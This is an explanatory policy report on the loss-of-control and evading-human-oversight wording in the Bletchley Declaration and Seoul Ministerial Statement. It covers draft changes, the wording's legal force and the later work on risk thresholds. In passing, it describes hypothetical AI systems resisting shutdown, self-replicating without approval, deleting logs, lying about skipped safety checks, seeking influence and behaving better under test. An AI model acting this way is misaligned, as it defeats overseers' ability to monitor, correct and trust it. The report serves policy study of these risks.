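# Loss of control and evading human oversight in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement: the wording and its use by lawmakers

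## What are the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement?

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement are two short texts on the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence, which governments agreed at international summits in November 2023 and May 2024. Neither is legally binding. Most of their paragraphs concern cooperation, innovation and sharing the gains from AI, but each has a passage about people losing control of very capable AI systems. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Capability means what a model can do, and propensity means what it tends to do.

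Legislators in the European Union and the United States have since written laws and bills about the same danger, sometimes in similar language. Similar wording is not proof that they took it from the summits, though some may have, so each text needs to be checked separately.

### Who agreed to what

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The attending countries agreed to the Declaration on the first day, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's official copy, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union. The list is headed "countries represented", although news reports usually refer to signatures. Press counts also vary. RNZ, in *A.I safety commitment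 signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), wrongly gave 29 countries as well as the EU.

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, co-chaired by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the Ministerial Statement on the second day. Twenty-five countries are on the original lists for both texts, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, France and Germany. Brazil, China and Ireland are only on the Bletchley list, while Mexico and New Zealand are only on the Seoul list. New Zealand had sent nobody to Bletchley but joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024. Its technology minister, Judith Collins, announced this in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, a release published by Scoop. Mexico is therefore the only country that has agreed to the Seoul statement but not the Bletchley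 Declaration.

China's absence most weakens any claim that the Seoul passage is a global consensus. MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that China took part in the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement. China has therefore agreed to the Bletchley phrase about control but not to the more specific Seoul passage about evading oversight. Ireland's absence matters less because the EU, of which it is a member, joined both texts.

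### The four Seoul documents

The AI Seoul Summit produced four documents whose names are easy to confuse. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), for instance, puts three separate government texts on one page under the name of the first.

| Document | Date | Who agreed it | Passage on evading human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | None |
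| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science | 21 May 2024 | The same leaders, as an annex to their Declaration | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | AI companies | A separate set of company pledges |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Paragraph 1.4 |

The leaders' text, which the UK Government published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), is general. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, calls for national frameworks that can work together, and "notes" the companies' commitments without adopting them. The annex covers scientific cooperation, such as shared tests, data sets and research capacity. Neither mentions models that evade human oversight. That language is in the ministers' statement, which 28 parties agreed to. Attributing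 it to "the Seoul Declaration" names the wrong document and the wrong set of countries, since eleven parties agreed to the leaders' text.

Paragraph 1.4 of the Ministerial Statement gives examples of how a model might evade oversight. One is "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an AI system copies itself, keeps itself running and adjusts to new conditions without human help. The ministers limited this to cases "without explicit human approval or permission".

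### Frontier AI, alignment, oversight and loss of control

Both texts concern *frontier AI*. The Bletchley Declaration defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes narrow AI, built for a specific job, if its capabilities could cause harm. The standard rises as models improve, so a system at the frontier in November 2023 is well behind it now. The Declaration gives no fixed number, such as an amount of computing power, that officials could use to decide whether a model qualifies.

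*Alignment* means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments initiated at Bletchley, defines it more fully as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The report adds that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The Bletchley wording, "human intent", does not specify which.

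One experiment shows how an AI system can go wrong without anyone meaning harm. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, reaching that spot and collecting the coin had earned the same reward, and the agent had learnt the wrong goal. This is a harmless example of misalignment, and roughly what "unintended" covers in the Bletchley phrase.

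*Human oversight* is people's ability to monitor an AI system and to intervene in what it does. Both summit texts use the phrase. The Bletchley Declaration includes it, between safety and ethics, in a long list of matters that need attention, one paragraph before the sentence on control. The Seoul statement mentions it first as something a dangerous model might evade and then, at the end of the same paragraph, as a safeguard that developers should build in.

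Most people now call the whole subject *loss of control*, though neither text uses the phrase. Definitions mostly agree that it means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, but they differ on how bad the situation must get before the term applies.

In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control "and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". They distinguish these cases from everyday failures in which a model produces something its developer did not want. Their glossary's definition is slightly softer, with "no clear path to regaining control" as the last condition. If engineers at first had no clear path but found an easy one two days later, the episode would have met the glossary's definition but not the chapter's. The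 discussion below uses the chapter's definition because it is more precise.

Even that version is read in different ways. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a 2026 paper on emergency response, adopts it on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic or existential risk. The paper seems to be adding that limit itself, since the definition depends on whether people can regain control and doesn't mention how much damage the system does in the meantime. The paper also acknowledges in a footnote that an irrecoverable loss of control need not end in catastrophe.

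Others set a much lower threshold. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss-of-control events, called the term "poorly defined to date". The study points out that, read literally, the term already covers a chatbot that gets around a guardrail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature never explains what being in control would consist of, so it is hard to tell what has been lost. It also reports a proposal to rate cases by severity and persistence, which would at least make these disagreements visible.

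Sources also differ on which kinds of loss of control they group together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, and passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they have little say. Bengio and colleagues cover the passive kind in a different chapter. The Seoul passage fits only the active kind, because evading oversight is something a model does. The Bletchley phrase "issues of control" could cover either, though the words about alignment that follow it suggest the active kind.

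A statute can therefore use the words "loss of control" and mean something far narrower or far wider than the governments at either summit had in mind. All these definitions were written after Bletchley, so although they help readers sort the later laws, they are poor evidence of what the negotiators meant in 2023.

### What a declaration can and cannot do in law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Lawyers decide whether a text is a treaty mainly by asking whether the states meant it to be legally binding, and its title matters little.

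Both summit texts use non-binding language. The Bletchley governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". They promise to act "as appropriate" and accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. The Seoul ministers "recognize" that evading oversight could pose severe risks, which states a belief without committing anyone to act. The closest they came to setting a deadline was an "ambition" to develop proposals on dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds before the next summit, in France.

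No state can therefore take another before a tribunal for ignoring either text. Neither text makes it unlawful for a company to build a model prone to evading oversight, or requires any parliament to change its law. By contrast, the law firm RPC describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty on the subject. Countries including the United States and the United Kingdom signed it in September 2024.

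A declaration still has uses. It puts a government's agreement on record, so opponents and allies can quote it back to that government. It gives officials an agenda and a reason to fund it. It also gives legislators wording that dozens of governments have already accepted. If a legislature copies that wording into a statute, it has whatever legal force the statute gives it.

The force of the words "evade human oversight" depends on where in the law they appear, as three possible placements illustrate.

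The first is a *recital*, one of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law. The EU treaties require legislators to give reasons for their acts, and they do so in recitals. For example, legislators might write in a recital that advanced models could evade human oversight. Judges can use a recital to choose between two readings of an unclear article, but not to override a clear one. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it. Nobody can be fined for breaching a recital. American statutes often open with legislative findings, which serve a similar purpose.

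A statute might define "serious incident" to include any case in which a model evades human oversight. This definition requires nothing by itself and takes effect only when another section uses the term.

That other section is an *operative duty*. Suppose it requires developers to report every serious incident to a regulator within a set time, with a penalty for failing to report. If the definition of a serious incident includes a model evading oversight, a developer whose model does this must report it. Removing those words from the definition would narrow the duty, even if the text of the duty stayed the same. Borrowed wording can therefore matter much more in a definition than in a recital, though it has no legal force in a bill that has not passed.

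### How to tell whether a lawmaker borrowed the words

Two people who write about the same danger often use similar language even when neither has read the other. A claim that one borrowed from the other therefore needs a grade, and three grades are enough.

*Verbatim reuse* means that a later text repeats a distinctive string of words from an earlier one. "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" is distinctive because two drafters are very unlikely to arrive at it separately. "Human oversight" is so common in writing on AI that repeating it is not evidence of reuse.

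*Acknowledged source* means that the later text, or an official document explaining it, names the earlier one. The two texts may or may not share wording. For example, a legislature might cite a summit as its inspiration but write the text entirely in its own words.

*Parallel wording* means that two texts express a similar idea in different words and there is no evidence that one drew on the other. One may still have influenced the other.

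The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) is not a law, but it provides examples. In setting out its scope, it quotes verbatim the Bletchley sentence about "particular safety risks" at the frontier and names the Declaration as the source. Its chapter on loss of control has a table of relevant capabilities that includes deception, oversight evasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. These are nearly the same as the items in paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement, and the last matches word for word. But the table doesn't mention Seoul, and the matching words are a technical term that a specialist would use anyway, so a shared term like this earns the lowest grade at most.

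A match in wording then has to pass two checks, one of which is whether the dates fit. A law has separate dates for its proposal, amendments, final vote and publication, but the date that matters is when the phrase entered the draft. If that was before the summit, the summit cannot be the source, even if the law passed a year later. Some of the governments at these meetings were preparing their own legislation, so words could have moved from a draft law into a declaration as easily as the other way.

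The other check is whether the summit text and the statute both took the phrase from an earlier source, such as a research paper, company policy or government report. If they did, their wording will match even though neither copied the other. Researchers can rarely rule this out completely, because nobody can search every document that a drafter might have read. An exact match on a short technical phrase is therefore weak evidence of copying, while a match on a long, unusual phrase with no known earlier use is strong evidence.

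## How did the Bletchley Declaration arrive at "unintended issues of control"?

British officials spent about two months preparing the summit, and at first they used plainer words than the declaration's. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, named two categories of risk for the meeting to concentrate on. The first was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI to carry out a biological attack or a cyber-attack. The second was "loss of control", described as risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". This description already paired control with alignment, the two ideas in the declaration's final phrase. The online version is dated 31 October 2023, but most of the text is probably older, because much of it describes the weeks before the summit as still to come.

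The introduction also excluded misinformation, bias and mass automation from the summit's scope, because Britain thought other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better placed to deal with them.

A draft communiqué existed by 16 October and went to the governments due to attend. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy, and three days later Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The draft's warning about control was much more vivid than the final wording: AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Officials hoped to settle the text by 25 October.

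On that same day the British government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, which contains nearly the same words as the draft. *Frontier AI* says some experts worry that future systems "will seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", and immediately adds that others contest this. The paper came out nine days after the date on the draft, but officials were probably working on both at once, so it's unclear which text had the words first.

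The paper also describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems. People could increasingly hand important decisions to the systems until it became hard to take them back, or the systems could work to gain influence. To gain influence this way, a system would need a disposition to reduce human control and enough ability to succeed while people tried to stop it. The relevant abilities were manipulating people, breaking into computers, and autonomous replication and adaptation. According to the paper, no system of the time had the last of these, though AI agents could do some of the tasks involved. The paper calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and the government stated that the paper was not its policy.

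### The draft and the final text

The table sets the parts of the draft that Bloomberg quoted beside the final text, as the UK Government published it.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text of 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How large the risks are | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" | "potential intentional misuse" |
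| Control | "issues of control" | "unintended issues of control" |
| What the control problem is | "where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where that harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
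| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

The largest change is that the final text no longer describes an AI system doing anything. The draft described one that might try to gain influence at people's expense, but the final text mentions only "issues" relating to alignment. This wording covers more, because a system can depart from what people intend without seeking influence, as the agent that went to the coin's old position did. It is also much easier for governments to sign, since they could accept that alignment is a problem without accepting the disputed claim that AI systems might seek power.

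The change from "human control" to "human intent" also removed the idea of being able to stop a system, which is different from having a system that does what people want. A system might follow its instructions perfectly even though nobody could switch it off, while another might constantly misbehave but have a reliable off switch. The draft's wording about reducing human control fits the first system better than the final wording does, at least if the system itself had removed the switch. The final text keeps the word "control" but describes the problem as one of alignment.

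The Declaration contrasts "unintended issues of control" with "intentional misuse", distinguishing the risks by whether a person meant to cause them. The draft described misuse by what people do and the control problem by what AI systems do.

The draft called the risks from misuse and control "the most significant", which ranked them above every other risk at the frontier. The final text calls them "substantial", which leaves room for other risks to be just as large. The word "may" also moved. The draft stated that the risks arise, and used "may" for what AI systems might seek. In the final text, the risks themselves "may arise". The misuse was already "potential", so that half of the sentence is now hedged twice.

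A "dangerous" capability is bad by definition, but a "significant" one could be useful, such as the ability to design medicines. "Potentially harmful" is closer in meaning to "dangerous", though it suggests that the harm depends on how someone uses the capability. The draft also referred to narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities", which the final text changed to "capabilities that cause harm".

Most of these edits softened the text, but not all of them. "Significant" harm became "serious" harm, which is if anything stronger, and "even catastrophic" stayed in, although the phrase had made Bloomberg's headline. The final text also adds that frontier capabilities are "hard to predict". The softening went well beyond the passage on control. The draft's statement that AI "must" be human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible became "should", and "clear" evaluation metrics became "appropriate"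 ones. This looks like ordinary diplomatic editing of a whole document, which makes it harder to argue that someone singled out loss of control.

### Who asked for the changes?

There seems to be no public account of who asked for any of them, so explanations of the motive are inferences. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States had ruled out any reference to existential risk in the 2025 Paris statement. No similar report has surfaced for Bletchley. Fortune (2023) mentioned a "flurry of lobbying" before the event and described the modest result as unsurprising, but it didn't connect any lobbyist to a particular phrase.

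The British government seems an unlikely source of the objections. It published the draft's language about AI systems seeking influence on the day by which it had hoped to finish the communiqué. Its 1 November press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still used the draft's phrase "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities". The press office may have been working from an older version, but British officials were apparently comfortable with the word "dangerous" to the end.

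The European Union is not an obvious candidate either. Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the summit's approach to match its own AI legislation, including a focus on advanced systems slipping out of control. It may have preferred different wording, but it doesn't seem to have wanted the subject removed.

ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview with the prime minister's representative in the preparations, makes it less likely that China was behind the edits. Clifford recalled that talks in Beijing were more like "pushing on an open door" than his team had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI he heard a presentation that covered autonomous replication, and he was struck by how closely Chinese lists of AI risks resembled Western ones. But the academy's presentation did not necessarily reflect China's negotiating position, and Clifford did not discuss the edits.

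He did say that the British had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin". This points to what is probably the simplest explanation, that 28 countries and the EU would have had to state the idea of power-seeking AI as their own view in a declaration, whereas officials could attribute it to "some experts" in a discussion paper and note that others disagreed. Any government that doubted the claim, or hadn't yet formed a view, had a reason to ask for something vaguer. The phrase about alignment was already common among researchers and could be used instead.

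### Does "unintended" leave out systems built to escape?

Suppose someone builds an AI agent, instructs it to copy itself across the internet and resist being shut down, and releases it. People have lost control of the agent, but its builder intended that, so the phrase "unintended issues of control", read literally, does not cover this case. Nor has the agent failed to align with the builder's intent, because it is doing what the builder wanted.

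"Capabilities and risks from frontier AI", the discussion paper, counts loss of control as such even when someone intends it. It gives two reasons why a system might be disposed to reduce human control: a bad actor instructs it to, or it has unintended goals. It also mentions people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor and might want it to take over. The Declaration's phrase matches only the second reason, so the first has to come under "intentional misuse", in the other half of the sentence.

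"Unintended" is best read literally, as unintended by the builder. It could be read more generously as unintended by society, or by whoever ends up losing control, which would make the builder's wishes irrelevant. But then the word would add almost nothing, since hardly anyone loses control on purpose, and it would no longer contrast with "intentional", which clearly refers to the person doing the misusing. The literal reading leaves out agents whose builders meant them to escape control, but this gap is small because most governments would readily call releasing such an agent misuse.

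The phrase "unintended issues of control" does cover carelessness. A developer who sees in testing that a model resists shutdown, and releases it anyway to beat a competitor, can foresee losing control of it but doesn't intend to.

The gradual kind of loss of control probably fits the phrase too. Companies and ministries hand each decision to an AI system deliberately, but the eventual dependence may be something nobody wanted. The discussion paper suggests that the reference to alignment covers this kind as well as systems that resist people. Its section on gradual handover is about handing control to *misaligned* systems, and includes recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content.

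The Declaration mentions control a second time, without the earlier qualifiers, in a paragraph on developers. Governments encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Without "unintended", the phrase covers an agent built to escape as well as one that escapes by accident. "Prevent" is also more demanding than "mitigate", although governments are still only encouraging these steps. Bloomberg's quotation from the draft stops just before the "prevent" clause, so it is unclear whether the clause was there from the start or negotiators added it later.

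The difference between the two mentions matters if legislators copy only one, and the EU recital discussed later repeats the one containing "unintended".

### What ministers and experts discussed in the room

Whatever the reason for the Declaration's wording, the British hosts used the term "loss of control" at the summit and devoted a roundtable to it on the first day. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the discussion. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises that roundtable and seven others.

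The summary begins by describing the AI systems of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled", because they needed a person to prompt them, usually failed at planning over time towards a goal, and could take few actions in the real world. A week earlier, the discussion paper had similarly reported that AI agents often got stuck in loops and could not correct their own mistakes. Participants expected later models to improve on all these points.

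The summary said that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". It also said there was not enough evidence to rule out that future systems might pose such a risk if "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". This treats misuse as one possible route to the same disaster, which is closer to the discussion paper's approach than to the Declaration's, which puts misuse and control in separate categories. The wording about evading oversight was in this British summit document more than six months before ministers used similar wording in Seoul.

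The summary then goes much further than the Declaration, suggesting that it might be suitable to place greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause". People would continue to benefit from existing AI while researchers worked on safety. Whether this was a good idea would depend on governments' ability to stop bad actors from getting round it.

Britain published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit and stated that they were not British policy. Officials discussed the points with each roundtable's chair, but no country signed them, so it would be wrong to cite this summary as a position of the Bletchley governments. The Declaration does not mention a pause. The summary still shows that the subject was open for discussion on the day governments agreed the milder text.

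Readers could take quite different things from it. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quoted the reassuring remarks about current systems as a sign that the mood had cooled after a year of warnings about AI doom, but he did not mention the possible pause.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, instead used stronger wording than the Declaration. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he told the summit on 2 November that British analysis had covered everything from bias to "losing control of AI completely". He then described the Declaration as the first international statement about the nature of all those risks. A country that had agreed only to "issues of control" might reasonably have thought he was overstating what the Declaration said.

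### Objections to the wording, and replies

Some critics thought any emphasis on losing control was a mistake because it drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made this point in a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit, asking whether it isn't existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan. Frank reported that many civil society groups went further and saw the narrow agenda as a corporate takeover of AI safety. Most of the groups in town for the summit had not been invited to it, so they met separately at the British Library.

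Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, feared that an overhyped existential threat from AI could divert effort from other problems. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while neglecting the flaws in ordinary software that made large-scale theft and disruption possible. Still, he thought the summit was a good idea, and he expected even the wildest optimist to concede that somebody should monitor the extreme risks.

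The official reply came in the UK Government's chair's summary, which recorded participants as noting that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* said worries about a narrow focus on safety had turned out "somewhat misplaced", since the Declaration also covers human rights and the UN's development goals.

That second reply is only partly convincing. The Declaration does list fairness, privacy and bias among the matters governments need to address, and calls them critically important, but its agenda for joint work is explicitly about frontier AI risk. The discussion paper contains a more interesting answer, which hardly anyone seems to have used. It describes a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. On that view the same research might help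 with both bias and frontier risks, and the Declaration's vague phrase about human intent arguably suits Harris's healthcare algorithm better than the draft's wording about power-seeking machines would have.

Other critics complained that the wording was too weak. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the outcome as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *On the UK Summit* that the language on the most important issues had been softened, though he judged the summit highly positive overall. The passage about control was indeed softened from the October draft, but the final text kept the word "catastrophic".

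One expert quoted in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made a technical version of the complaint, warning that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined". If so, the negotiators had replaced a fairly clear description of a danger with a term that specialists were still defining. Anyone who later tried to check whether a model raised "issues of control" in the Declaration's sense would have had little guidance.

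Defenders of the wording usually argued that weak language can be worth more than strong language if many more countries accept it. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the text stopped short of mentioning AI takeover and gave the wording "maybe B+", but was much more impressed by the number and importance of the countries behind it. Clifford made a similar case in his interview with ChinaTalk. He believed China felt behind in AI in late 2023, which made it unusually willing to talk, and he wasn't sure the same text would have been possible even six months later. He wanted to get some agreed language into writing while China was still willing.

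## What does the Seoul statement say about evading oversight, and what followed?

Six months after Bletchley, ministers in Seoul were much more specific about control. Paragraph 1.4 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has one sentence about a danger and one about what to do. The danger is that a frontier model or system might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example through "safeguard circumvention", "manipulation and deception", and "autonomous replication and adaptation".

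### The danger, clause by clause

The ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by such a model, and they hedged again by calling the capability "potential". They used the same wording one paragraph earlier for models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, so the hedging doesn't suggest special doubt about this risk. In that earlier paragraph, they also explained that they were referring to severe risks "in context and without appropriate mitigations", meaning how dangerous a model would be in its setting if nobody had acted to reduce the danger.

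The paragraph on evading oversight covers models with either the capability or the propensity to do so. That includes a model that could switch off its own monitoring but never tries, and one that often tries but always fails. The ministers mentioned only capability in the paragraph on weapons, probably because a person supplies the intention there and the model only has to be useful.

Evaluators test a model's capabilities and propensities differently. To measure a capability, they tell the model to attempt something and help it do as well as it can. To measure a propensity, they put the model in a situation where evading oversight would be useful, avoid suggesting it, and watch what happens. A capability test can fail because the evaluators didn't elicit the model's best performance, and a propensity test can also fail because the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

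Evading oversight is slightly different from escaping control. A model could evade oversight by deleting the record of what it did, while running on a server that its developer could still turn off.

In paragraph 1.4, "safeguard circumvention" means a model getting round the safeguards, although people often use similar words for users who trick a chatbot into answering a forbidden question. The ministers dealt with attacks by people in paragraph 1.2, where the criteria for assessing risk include "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation". "Manipulation and deception" in 1.4 likewise means a model misleading the people in charge of it, for example by reporting that it had completed a safety check it had skipped. The word "including" before the three examples leaves the list open, so a model that evaded oversight in another way would still count.

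### Does the approval clause cover all three examples?

The list ends with the phrase "conducted without explicit human approval or permission", which could apply only to replication and adaptation, or to all three examples.

The narrow reading is more natural. The words come directly after "autonomous replication and adaptation", with no comma, and "conducted" suits replication better than deception. Limiting the replication clause also makes practical sense, because an operator may reasonably want an AI system to start more copies of itself when demand rises, and the ministers presumably didn't want to call that a severe risk.

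In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the US Supreme Court interpreted a statute with a list built in the same way, which named three kinds of offence and then added a qualifying phrase. Six justices applied the phrase only to the last offence, and two dissented because they thought ordinary readers would apply it to the whole list. The case shows that both readings of the Seoul statement are plausible.

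Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* linked the approval clause only to models acting autonomously. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the day of the agreement, left the clause out of both its summaries of the paragraph. Anyone who read only the release would think ministers had called all autonomous replication a potential severe risk, including replication that an operator had approved.

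The choice of reading matters less for the other two examples. On the broad reading, the list would not cover deception that a developer approved in a controlled test. But the opening words of the sentence already exclude most such cases, because a model that deceives people with their approval is hardly evading their oversight.

The words "explicit" and "human" matter more. If an operator tells an agent to keep a service running no matter what, and the agent copies itself to another company's server, the clause covers it because nobody explicitly approved the copying. But if a criminal tells an agent to spread, a human has explicitly approved it, so the clause, read literally, leaves much the same gap as "unintended" did at Bletchley. The ministers partly closed that gap in their next sentence, which mentions "misuse or misalignment".

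### The remedy is oversight

In the next sentence, the ministers asked for more empirical data on the risks from models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can pursue a goal over many steps with little help. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing" misuse or misalignment of such models. "Necessity" is a strong word here, since the ministers mostly encourage and recognise in the rest of the statement. To prevent misuse or misalignment, they suggested that governments work with developers on safeguards, "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight".

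This is somewhat circular, since the remedy for a model that evades oversight is more oversight. It makes more sense if "capacity" means tools that developers build before anything goes wrong, such as activity logs, a requirement to ask before taking risky actions, and a way to suspend the system. "Meaningful" presumably rules out oversight by an employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day without reading.

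Human oversight should work fairly well against an agent that copies itself openly, because someone can see the copies and delete them. It is weaker against a deceptive model, because the overseer depends on information that the model may have falsified. The ministers did not discuss this difficulty or say how developers should show that their oversight still works.

### How does this compare with Bletchley?

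The Seoul paragraph names behaviours, so an evaluator can test whether a model deceives its supervisor or copies itself to another machine. There is no such test for "issues of control", the phrase in the UK Government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul wording would also be more useful to somebody drafting a law, who has to describe an event clearly enough for a company to know when it has happened.

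The Seoul statement gave control of AI more prominence than the Bletchley Declaration had. At Bletchley, governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul, ministers described only two severe risks in detail, evading oversight and assisting with chemical or biological weapons. Cyberattacks were not among them. Reporters noticed the change. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), an Associated Press story, mentioned AI's "ability to dodge human control" in its opening sentence.

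The comparison with weapons has two limits. First, the ministers could cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution in their paragraph on weapons, but they cited no law in the paragraph on oversight. Second, the Seoul statement is more specific about the danger than the Bletchley Declaration, but it is milder about how bad the result might be and never uses the word "catastrophic", which remained in the Declaration after editing.

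### What happened to the promise about thresholds?

A threshold, as ministers and researchers use the word here, is a point fixed in advance at which people must do something more about a risk. For evading oversight, it might be a model's completing half of a standard set of replication tasks without help, after which its developer would have to add safeguards before releasing it. (This example is hypothetical.)

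In paragraph 1.2, the ministers acknowledged their role in identifying thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation. In paragraph W3, they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify these thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

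The publicity overstated what the ministers had promised. The UK government announced that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds", though its next paragraph correctly called the proposals an ambition. Computer Weekly's headline described 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines". The ministers could have met the ambition in W3 by circulating a few options that everyone then rejected.

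Most of the visible work went through the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. It opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* in 2024 and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. An expert survey ran at about the same time. In November 2024, researchers showed one of the OECD's expert groups preliminary results from 166 experts in the survey and 45 participants in the consultation (OECD, 2025).

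In the same month, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) set out a shared approach to assessing risk, citing the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul leaders' Statement of Intent. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises the qualities the institutes wanted in an assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility, in its entry *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). A regulator using an assessment with these qualities would still have to decide what result was unacceptable.

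The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. Three days earlier, experts at a side event were still debating whether to have thresholds at all. The event's programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), includes a panel called "Why (or why not) thresholds?" and lists the Seoul ministers' "ambition" among recent initiatives. *AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, quoted paragraph 1.2 and offered recommendations for Paris. But the governments agreed on no thresholds, and they do not seem to have published a set of proposals either.

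Schuett, Choi and colleagues published the full results of their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in August 2025, six months after the deadline, and wrote that it was still unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate. They had invited 379 experts to give their views on 98 statements. Respondents generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and how many tiers there should be. Some questioned whether thresholds were a suitable tool, although the survey had not asked them that directly.

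One difficulty is that "threshold" has several meanings. Schuett and colleagues distinguish a *risk threshold*, defined by the probability and severity of harm, from a *capability threshold*, defined by what a model can do and what safeguards would be adequate. A *red line* is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and a *training compute threshold* depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. W3 calls for both a level of risk and a list of capabilities but doesn't explain how to get from one to the other. That step is hard because someone would have to estimate how much likelier a disaster becomes when a model can, for example, rent its own servers.

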